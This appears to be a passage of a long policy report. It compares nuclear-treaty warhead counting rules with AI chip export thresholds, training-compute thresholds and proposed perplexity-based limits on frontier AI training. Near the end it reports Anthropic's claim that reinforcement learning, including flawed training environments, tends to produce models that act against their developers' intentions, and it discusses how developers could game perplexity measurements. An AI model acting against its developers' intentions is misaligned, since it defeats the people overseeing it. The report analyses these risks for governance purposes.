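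The count leaves out 2,100 weapons, more than half of what the force can carry. The 150th cruise-missile bomber counts as ten warheads toward the limit, while the 151st counts as twenty.

Both governments knew that the rules left weapons out of the count. Ronald Reagan, whose administration began the START talks, called ballistic missiles the "most destabilizing nuclear systems" in 1982 and proposed deeper cuts in their warheads than in bomber weapons. A missile can travel between the two countries in about half an hour and cannot be recalled, while a bomber takes hours and can turn back. Pifer (2010) points out in *New START* that a bomber also has to get past air defences, which the treaty did not limit. Bombers therefore suit retaliation better than a surprise attack, and counting fewer weapons than they carry gives a state a reason to put its weapons on bombers instead of missiles.

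Pifer, a retired American diplomat, says the United States pushed for the discount. The Soviet Union had less to fear from it than one might expect from the two countries' different allowances. If each side used its full allowance of discounted cruise-missile bombers, the United States could leave 150 × 10 = 1,500 weapons out of the count and the Soviet Union 180 × 8 = 1,440.

General Colin Powell told Congress that the United States was moving to 6,500 "accountable" warheads, which would mean 9,500 actual ones. Arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis quotes Powell in *Prague Treaty Cuts Are Modest, Real* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) and calls the 3,000-warhead difference a "slush fund".

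### When the fixed numbers were too high

By 2009 the rules were overcounting warheads instead of undercounting them. In the last START I data exchange, that July, they attributed more than 5,900 warheads to the United States, but Pifer estimates that it had deployed about 2,200. They attributed almost 3,900 to Russia, which had probably deployed 2,600 to 2,700.

Part of the American excess consisted of weapons that no longer existed. The treaty kept counting warheads for an empty silo or launch tube until crews destroyed it by the treaty's procedures, which were expensive. The US Navy had converted four Trident submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles without cutting out their missile sections. Each still counted as 24 missiles with eight warheads apiece, or 768 warheads for the four. Fifty silos that had held the ten-warhead Peacekeeper missile until 2005 added another 500. Together,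 the submarines and silos account for about a third of the excess. Much of the rest probably came from working missiles that carried fewer warheads than the rules assigned them and from retired B-52s that the air force had parked in the desert.

Lowenthal warned in 1982 that counting missiles at their tested maximum would encourage owners to load them fully. The United States instead loaded fewer warheads because it no longer wanted so many, and the 6,000 limit still left it room for more.

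The overcount did reflect how many warheads a missile could soon carry. A Trident missile with four warheads has space for four more. Pifer estimated in 2010 that the United States could return stored warheads to its missiles within months and deploy perhaps more than 3,000. Counting the four warheads a missile carries today is more useful to a government that fears an attack tomorrow, while counting all eight is more useful to one that fears a rapid build-up over the next year.

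### Counting the actual load

The Moscow Treaty of 2002 dropped attribution. It limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012 but did not define the term. The United States counted bomber weapons stored at bomber bases, while Russia did not count its own because they were not on the aircraft. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported that the United States then moved large numbers of bombs and cruise missiles from its bomber bases to central depots. This reduced the count under the American definition without destroying any weapons.

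New START, signed in April 2010 and in force from February 2011, had three limits:

- 1,550 deployed warheads;
- 700 deployed missiles and nuclear-armed heavy bombers;
- 800 launchers and nuclear-armed heavy bombers, whether deployed or not.

For missiles, New START counted the warheads actually on each one. Two missiles of the same type could carry different numbers, and the owner could change them at any time. This suited the US Navy, which loaded its Trident missiles unevenly. New START also dropped START I's detailed conditions for downloading, which means removing warheads from a missile.

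Each side declared its total every six months, and the other could check it with up to ten inspections a year at missile and bomber bases. At a missile base, the hosts first gave the inspectors a list of how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked a missile, and the hosts had to let them see how many warheads were on it. Because the list came first, the hosts could not change it to suit the missile chosen.

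This check is more likely to catch cheating the more widespread it is. If a tenth of the missiles carried extra warheads and inspectors chose missiles at random, ten inspections would have a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of finding at least one violation. If only one missile in a hundred did, the chance would be just under 10%. A few overloaded missiles could therefore escape notice for years, but a programme large enough to change the military balance would run a considerable risk of detection.

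### One warhead per bomber

Inspectors could not count a bomber's load in the same way because neither country routinely kept nuclear weapons on its bombers. The treaty therefore assigned each bomber one warhead, even if it could carry 20. American officials said they had wanted to count the real number of bomber weapons, but that Russia would not allow inspections of the weapon bunkers at its bomber bases.

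As noted earlier, Kristensen estimated in 2010 that this rule would leave out about 450 deployed American warheads and 860 Russian ones. The official count would have been about 1,650 for the United States and 1,740 for Russia. He called the bomber rule "fake". The 36 bombers at Russia's Engels air base would count as 36 weapons, although its bunkers might hold hundreds. He asked why the negotiators had chosen to count one weapon per bomber instead of ten, as in START I, or twelve, a medium load. He also pointed out that the treaty did not require either side to destroy a warhead.

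The number of warheads assigned to each bomber also affected how many a state could put on missiles. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, so 60 nuclear bombers, roughly what Lewis expected the United States to keep, would use 60 of the 1,550 allowed warheads and leave 1,490 for missiles. If each bomber had counted as ten, only 950 would have been left. A rule that favours bombers because they are slower than missiles can therefore allow more missile warheads.

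Defenders of the treaty replied that counting one warhead per bomber was more accurate than it looked. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010) argued that the rule overstates the number deployed, since bombers normally carry no nuclear weapons. This is correct if "deployed" means loaded on an aircraft. But a bomb stored beside the runway can be used much sooner than one in a distant depot, and under the Moscow Treaty the United States had counted weapons stored at bomber bases.

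The Center also suggested that any advantage from the rule would go to the United States, which had more nuclear-capable bombers. By Kristensen's count, however, the rule left out nearly twice as many Russian weapons as American ones. These claims can both be true, because the United States had already moved many of its bomber weapons off the bases, leaving fewer there to go uncounted. It could bring them back without adding to its total under the 1,550-warhead limit.

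A second reply was that START I had discounted bombers too. Arms Control Wonk pointed out more broadly that none of the three treaties since 1991 counted actual bomber loads. The precedent supports a discount, but not one this large. START I counted an American bomber with 20 cruise missiles as ten warheads, while New START counted it as one.

### Whether the cuts were real

Lewis's main defence was that the warhead limit worked together with the limits on missiles and bombers. Under START I's rules, the United States was still counted as having 1,189 delivery vehicles, including 308 phantoms such as empty silos and converted submarines. New START would remove those largely by changing the rules or simplifying elimination procedures. But Lewis estimated that the United States would then have to convert or eliminate about 100 more to reach 700, and called these cuts modest but real.

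Critics on the right thought New START too permissive towards Russia. The Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* (2010) objected that the treaty had dropped START I's cap on cruise missiles per bomber, so Russia could add weapons without limit. It cited a Russian news agency's estimate that Russia could keep 2,100 strategic warheads under the new rules. The Obama administration claimed that the treaty cut permitted warheads by 30%, from the Moscow Treaty's 2,200 to 1,550, which the assessment called "false". Kristensen and Lewis, who disagreed about the treaty's value, also thought this comparison misleading because the two treaties counted different things.

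Other parts of the Heritage assessment relied on weapons that Russia did not have. It warned that Russia could hang ICBMs with several warheads from an aircraft and count the whole load as one, or put ICBMs on trains, which the treaty did not mention. According to the Congressional Research Service, the treaty defined an ICBM launcher broadly enough to include one on a railway car. Russia had closed its last base for rail-based ICBMs in 2007.

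The figures that the two governments later declared make it possible to test some of these claims:

| Declared total | United States, February 2011 | United States, September 2021 | Russia, February 2011 | Russia, September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads | 1,800 | 1,389 | 1,537 | 1,458 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 882 | 665 | 521 | 527 |
| All launchers and bombers | 1,124 | 800 | 865 | 742 |

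The American warhead count fell by 23% and the Russian one by 5%. The bomber rule applied at both dates, so it can explain almost none of the American fall, and Lewis was right about the United States. Russia was already below two of the three limits when the treaty took effect, as its critics had said. But it had to remove at least 65 launchers or bombers to get under 800, although the Heritage assessment had claimed that neither launcher limit would require Russian reductions. Russia's warhead count rose to 1,796 in September 2016, which broke no rule because the limits applied only from February 2018. By then Russia had reduced the count to 1,444.

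### Converted tubes and bombers

The United States reached its total of exactly 800 partly by excluding submarine launch tubes and bombers that Russia thought should still count. START I had required the removal of a submarine's entire missile section before its tubes stopped counting. New START let a state exclude individual tubes by disabling them, and bombers by refitting them for conventional weapons. As The War Zone's *Russia Says Its Own New Weapons Are Exempt* reports, the US Navy sealed four Trident tubes on each of 14 submarines, and the air force modified 41 B-52Hs so they could not deliver nuclear weapons.

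In February 2018 Russia said it could not confirm that these 56 tubes were permanently unable to launch missiles, or that these 41 bombers were permanently unable to carry nuclear weapons. If they had counted, the American total of launchers and bombers would have been 897, 12% over the limit. Fully loaded Trident missiles in the 56 tubes could carry 448 warheads.

Russia's underlying concern was that the United States could reverse the changes. The navy had reportedly removed the gas generators that push a missile out of its tube and bolted the hatches shut, and a shipyard could undo both. But the treaty listed removing the gas generators as a conversion procedure and did not explicitly require conversions to be permanent. The converting side had to show the result to the other side, which had no right to reject it. The United States held such exhibitions, and Russian inspectors could return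 to check that nothing had changed.

The treaty's text supported the American position better. As with the claim to an extra 3,000 tons for Lexington and Saratoga, the United States acted openly, and no outside body could settle the question. The two sides could discuss it in the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission, but the commission could not decide it. In February 2021 the two sides extended the treaty for five years, the most it allowed, without resolving the dispute.

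### Suspension

Inspections had already stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia barred the United States from resuming them, and in November it called off a meeting of the commission. On 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty, which the text did not provide for. *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos 2023) lists Russia's grievances. Russia accused the United States of a "material breach" over the converted tubes and bombers. It also complained that sanctions kept its inspectors from travelling, and that the United States was asking to inspect bases that Ukraine had tried to attack with American help.

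The United States disputed each point and replied that Russian inspectors had visas and usable air routes. Putin's chief complaint was that the West sought Russia's "strategic defeat" in Ukraine, which changes to submarine hatches would not have addressed. The conversion dispute was five years old by then, and Russia had agreed to extend the treaty despite it.

Russia promised to stay within the three limits but stopped sending data and notifications. The United States withheld its own data from March 2023 and its notifications from June. This left both sides with a limit on warheads but very little means of checking compliance.

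As a result, according to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the United States no longer received Russia's warhead total or the number at each base. It also wasn't told when a missile went into storage or a submarine into long-term maintenance, which would have taken warheads out of the deployed count. The department had high confidence that Russia did not exceed the treaty's limits on a large scale in 2024. But it thought Russia was close to the 1,550-warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. It therefore could not certify that Russia had complied. It also admitted that inspections and data would not have removed all the uncertainty.

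Any such excess would have violated the treaty, but it would not have been a false declaration, because Russia had stopped making declarations. The department noted that inspections had helped deter false declarations, because an inspector might pick a missile that had been falsely declared.

### After February 2026

In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's limits for one more year after the treaty expired. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the offer did not include verification. President Donald Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea but apparently gave no formal answer before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day Trump wrote that the United States should work on a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty instead of extending the old one. The War Zone reported that when the White House press secretary was asked whether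 the two sides had agreed to keep to the limits for the time being, she replied, "Not to my knowledge".

Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a looser understanding, an apparent handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked. In August, when the six months were over, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had refused dialogue under current conditions.

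The position had not visibly changed by late 2026. On 11 November the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led military alliance, expressed regret that nobody had put Russia's proposal into effect, according to *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026), from the state news agency Sputnik. A week later, Blinova (2026) reported in Sputnik's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* that Putin, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed at a summit in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, a general aim with no numbers attached.

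No treaty now requires the United States or Russia to count its strategic warheads by a common rule or to tell the other how many it has. The two countries do not appear to have replaced the exchange of warhead figures that stopped in 2023. A separate 1988 agreement still provides for advance notice of ballistic missile launches, but these notices do not show the size of either country's force. Russia said when it suspended New START that it would keep sending them.

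Satellites can still verify much of what they verified for SALT I. The Deep Cuts Commission (2023), a group of American, Russian and German specialists, judged that each side could probably count the other's missiles, launchers and heavy bombers with fairly high confidence, but would grow less sure about warheads without notifications and inspections.

Either side could also add warheads faster than anything else. In 2010 Kristensen thought that Russia's missiles were loaded nearly to capacity and that the United States had most of the spare room. But on 3 February 2026 Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators for New START, warned the Senate Armed Services Committee that Russia could quickly pull ahead in loading more warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. New START no longer obliges the United States to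 keep the 56 Trident tubes sealed.

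## Chip limits and training-compute thresholds since 2022

In October 2022, four months before Russia suspended New START, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began to require a licence for exports of advanced AI chips to China, under *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Because the rule was not a treaty, the United States could rewrite it without China's consent. The officials who drafted it worried about what China might do with AI, particularly in weapons, but like the naval negotiators they had to limit a proxy, in this case the numerical specifications of a chip.

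### The A800 and H800

Developers train a large AI model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips constantly exchange results. The 2022 rule therefore covered a chip only if it reached two thresholds:

- a processing score of 4,800, which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation;
- a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), which the law firm Covington, in *US Imposes Additional Export Controls* (2022), describes as the total rate of transfer to and from other chips, excluding memory.

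Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, sold two chips that reached both thresholds. The A100 scored 4,992 and had a link speed of exactly 600 GB/s. The newer H100 scored about 15,800 and had a link speed of 900 GB/s.

The rule required a licence only for chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia had to change only one. For China, it made the A800 and H800, which reduced the link speed to 400 GB/s and kept the same processing scores as the originals. The H800 needed no licence, although its processing score was more than three times the threshold.

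The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes how the company's engineers coped with the slower links. During training, they avoided the common method of splitting each layer's calculations among several chips, which creates heavy traffic between them. They relied more on giving different layers to different chips, and scheduled the work so that the chips kept calculating while data was in transit. Each eight-chip server also had eight fast network cards for traffic with other servers.

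In October 2023 the bureau replaced the rule after learning that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI. By then the A800 and H800 had been on the market for 11 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's latest regulation-compliant H20 GPU for China has been delayed*. The naval powers took eight years to include small aircraft carriers in their count, but they needed one another's agreement to change the rules.

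### The H20

The new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), dropped link speed as a criterion. It renamed the processing score "total processing performance" and defined it more precisely, because companies had pointed out that there were several ways to calculate the old one. It also added a second measure:

performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres.

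Without this measure, a buyer could have combined many small chips, each below the limit, to match a restricted one. For chips meant for data centres, the two measures worked together:

| Total processing performance | Density at which controls applied |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | 3.2 or more |
| Under 1,600 | none |

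Exporters of some less powerful chips in these bands could notify the bureau in advance instead of applying for a licence.

Nvidia then prepared three more chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2. Tom's Hardware, in *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around U.S. export bans*, lists their processing speeds, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* gives the densities of the H20 and H100. Combined with Nvidia's published specifications and chip areas, they produce these figures:

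| Chip | Total processing performance | Density | Link speed, GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | none |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | none |

Each of Nvidia's new chips is just below a different threshold. The H20 is 1.3% under 2,400, the L20 is slightly under the density limit of 3.2, and the L2 is 3.5% under 1,600, below which the density limit does not apply. SemiAnalysis's *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line". The avoidance was lawful, and the chips came closer to their limits than most of the treaty cruisers had to theirs.

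The H20 was a poor chip for training, since the H100 could do 6.7 times as many operations per second. An eight-chip H20 server had 15% of the processing performance of one with H800s but cost about $200,000, compared with $280,000. Each unit of performance therefore cost nearly five times as much, which suggests that the 2023 rule achieved much of its purpose.

When a chip runs a finished model, known as inference, its memory speed often matters more than its processing speed. This is because a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and has to read its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory at each step. The H20 could read 4.0 terabytes per second, more than the H100. SemiAnalysis reported that one of the three chips, evidently the H20, was over 20% faster than the H100 at running large language models.

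The bureau had tightened its limit on processing but removed the one on link speed, so Nvidia could also restore the link speed it had cut a year earlier. In *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations*, Guru3D notes that the H20's links ran at 900 GB/s, compared with 400 GB/s for the A800.

### Memory speed and remote access

In April 2025 the United States began to require a licence for the H20 too, and for any chip that matched its memory or link speed. That summer it changed its policy and said it would grant licences. By January 2026 it was prepared to consider licences for much more powerful chips.

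The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse licences to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. It would instead judge applications case by case if a chip had a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 has about the same processing performance as the H100. AMD's MI325X, the rule's other example, scores about 20,900 by AMD's published specifications, so the limit seems to have been drawn around chips already on sale. The Washington treaty's 10,000-ton limit for cruisers was similarly based on existing ships, Britain's Hawkins class.

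The rule also capped an exporter's shipments of a chip product to China at half of what it had shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test chips from every shipment, although it could choose a representative sample.

China then restricted the trade as well, to reduce its dependence on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters article, reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the shipments had stopped but did not explain why.

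A Chinese company could also rent chips in another country. The bureau had noted reports of this in 2023, but its main thresholds still applied to exported chips, regardless of who later used them over the internet. In the earlier equation, rented computing was part of U, the capability outside the count. In November 2026 the bureau announced a remedy in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

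Under the new rule, exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies based in China or certain other countries. That is about 760 H100s or 5,100 H20s. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by dividing chips between connected buildings. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves these customers from the rest.

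### What training-compute thresholds count

Other laws count the computing that goes into a model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common approximation for language models is

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

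The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the European threshold and about a thirtieth of the Californian one.

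The two laws also count training compute differently. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model, and synthetic data is training material generated by another model. The European column below includes guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025.

| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own fine-tuning | counts | counts |
| Generating synthetic data | counts | not mentioned |
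| Modification by another company | that company normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute | that company is covered only if it has itself used enough compute to meet the threshold |
| Who reports | the developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will | the developer publishes a report with each new model; those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties |

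California's report does not have to state the training compute. One treaty proposal listed in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would go further than either law by setting a separate, lower limit on compute used after the main training run.

A model's coverage could depend on whether the compute used to generate synthetic training data counts. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP on training and 2 × 10²⁵ on generating the training data. Under the European rules, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. If California counts only the training compute, the model falls below the state's threshold. California could argue that generating the data was part of training, but the text of the law does not settle the question.

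The computing that a model uses to answer questions, called inference, is a closer parallel to a warship's fuel. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold laws and finds that none attaches a duty to inference. Yet "reasoning" models work through many intermediate steps before they answer, and Daley points out that extra computing during inference can add new capabilities without another training run. The thresholds count the training that teaches a model to reason but not the computing it later uses to answer.

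These uncounted operations can eventually outnumber those used in training. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter in use, or 7.4 × 10¹⁰ for a model like DeepSeek-V3. An answer of 1,000 tokens would take 7.4 × 10¹³ operations, and one with 50,000 tokens of reasoning would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵. A billion of the longer answers would take 3.7 × 10²⁴, slightly more than the model's training, but the model's official count would stay the same.

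Developers can also build a more capable model by adapting, enlarging or reusing parts of an existing one. Whether this avoids a threshold depends on how much of the earlier training compute the law counts.

Each developer calculates its own training compute, as each navy calculated its own standard displacement. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no regime has an independent technical means of checking whether the figure is accurate or whether the developer has disclosed every relevant training run. The European guidelines accept estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer whose model took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could estimate 0.95 × 10²⁵ in good faith and conclude that the model was below the threshold.

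### How the same compute buys more

Training methods improve, so a fixed amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months.

If C is the compute needed at the start and h is the halving time in months, the compute needed after t months is

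C × 0.5^(t ÷ h).

If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, a result that took 10²⁵ FLOP when European negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023 would take about 4.4 × 10²³ in December 2026, or 23 times less. Across the confidence interval, the reduction ranges from about 6 to 150 times. That uncertainty matters for anyone who wants to correct a threshold by formula. The estimate is also based on how well models predict text, so progress in the abilities that worry regulators may be faster or slower.

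The legal threshold applies to N, the number of operations in the earlier equation, while k, the capability from each operation, keeps rising. Developers raise k even if none of them is trying to avoid the law, because they all want to train more cheaply. Adding warheads to missiles, by contrast, took a decision and a construction programme.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) concludes that a fixed threshold would soon be out of date. It notes that the European Commission can change the European threshold, or add benchmarks, without a full vote of the European Parliament. There is no automatic formula for doing so.

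Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. It should fall as methods improve if the aim is to catch every model with a given dangerous ability, but rise as developers spend more on training if the aim is to single out the few most advanced models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶, which would leave out some models the law now covers.

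### Whether developers train to the threshold

There is no public evidence that any developer has planned a training run, or adjusted a reported figure, to stay below a compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3's training compute was well below both thresholds, but limited access to chips and the cost of training are enough to explain that.

AI developers also have less incentive to stay under a threshold than Nvidia had. Nvidia could lose the whole Chinese market for a chip that exceeded the export limits, while a developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP takes on paperwork and safety duties. A company that expected a larger model to be much better would probably accept those duties. The incentive could grow if a law prohibited training above a threshold.

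Avoidance of a training-compute threshold would also be harder to detect than avoidance of a chip limit. Nvidia's customers needed to know a chip's speed, so anyone could compare its specifications with the rule, whereas leading AI developers often keep their training compute secret. An unusual number of models just below 10²⁵ FLOP would suggest avoidance, but outsiders would have to estimate most of the figures. If those estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, a model trained with 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be hard to distinguish from one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵.

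## Indirect capability indicators as triggers for halting training

A developer whose model crosses the European or Californian compute threshold may continue training if it meets the duties that then apply. A stricter agreement would include a training trigger, an agreed finding that obliges the parties to halt frontier AI training. Ideally, the finding would be that a model has a dangerous ability, such as improving AI systems without human oversight, or is about to gain one. No instrument measures such abilities directly, so the parties would need an indirect capability indicator, a measurable quantity that they accept as a sign of what a system can do, such as its training compute or a test score.

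The trigger also has to come before the danger, because models keep improving between tests and while the parties carry out the halt. In the simplest case,

trigger level = danger level − rate of progress × (time between tests + time to halt) − measurement error.

On an invented scale, danger starts at 180 and the best models gain 2 points a month. If tests run every three months, halting takes a month and scores may be off by 3 points, the trigger should be set at 169. If models improve twice as fast, it should be set at 161. The danger level is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because nobody knows where it lies on any existing scale.

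### A compute cap in place of a capability limit

The most detailed draft of such an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would stop AI from advancing toward superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The aim concerns capability, but the numerical limits are on training compute:

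| Training compute, FLOP | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The proposed agreement would limit compute because parties that do not trust each other could verify the limits. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, so governments could locate the chips and monitor their use. The agreement would bar anyone from keeping more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide outside a monitored facility. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Running at 40% of that speed, 16 of them would reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days but would need five years to reach 10²⁴.

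Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, so they set the limit low. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, five times the proposed maximum. But if the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, in two years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will achieve what takes 8 × 10²⁴ today. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, and inspectors would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and other means. In the earlier equation, the draft caps N by counting chips and tries to stop k from growing by restricting research. The research restriction is much harder to verify, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm without a large number of chips.

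### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different indicator in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He proposed that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a definite milestone. Eight days later the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made a broader case in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

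Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. Developers train these models in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as solving problems or writing code, and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The proposal applies to the model as it stands after pretraining. To test it, the developer takes text that the model has not seen and records the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. For n tokens,

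log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n,

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity).

Log-perplexity measured in this way is also called pretraining loss. Here are two imaginary models reading the same four tokens:

| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to token 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Token 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Token 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Token 4 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Log-perplexity | 1.15 | 0.71 |
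| Perplexity | 3.16 | 2.04 |

On average, the earlier model's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among about three equally likely tokens, and the later model's to a choice between two. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on it has to be a minimum.

Pachocki argues that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from one fairly simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. If so, other progress in AI depends on progress in prediction. Perplexity also captures efficiency gains that a compute cap misses, because a better pretraining method lowers a model's loss even if the number of operations stays the same. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that perplexity remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete.

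OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, measured on text from its own codebase. In an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A limit set 0.15 below the best model of early 2026 would have looked almost seven years away on the old trend, but was less than a year away on the new one. The rates are uncertain because there are so few models. OpenAI also admits that its test text was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

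### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's figures, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

One is that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared it with Anthropic's own index of overall capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on the essay, lists these values:

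| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

All four are OpenAI models. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The index is Anthropic's own, but OpenAI's figures show a similar pattern. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that they show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in that time.

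According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay, Kaplan next objects that a developer can make the number look worse at almost no cost and without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns it zero probability, so its perplexity on any text with a Z is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable.

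An auditor would notice that at once, but a smaller distortion could be enough. Suppose a developer trains a model to give one token in every 250 a thousandth of the probability it otherwise would. The loss rises by ln 1,000 ÷ 250, or about 0.028, which is the whole gap in loss between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 if OpenAI's figures use natural logarithms. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and retrain the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities. They also warn that it may be unclear what counts as gaming, since a company can have honest reasons to change its training objective or the way it divides text into tokens.

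Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks for a model to practise on, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica, citing the same essay, adds that companies could find better training methods while they wait. Larsen and colleagues call such unused progress an overhang. It resembles the warheads that the United States kept in storage under START I, because a party that left the agreement could quickly use it.

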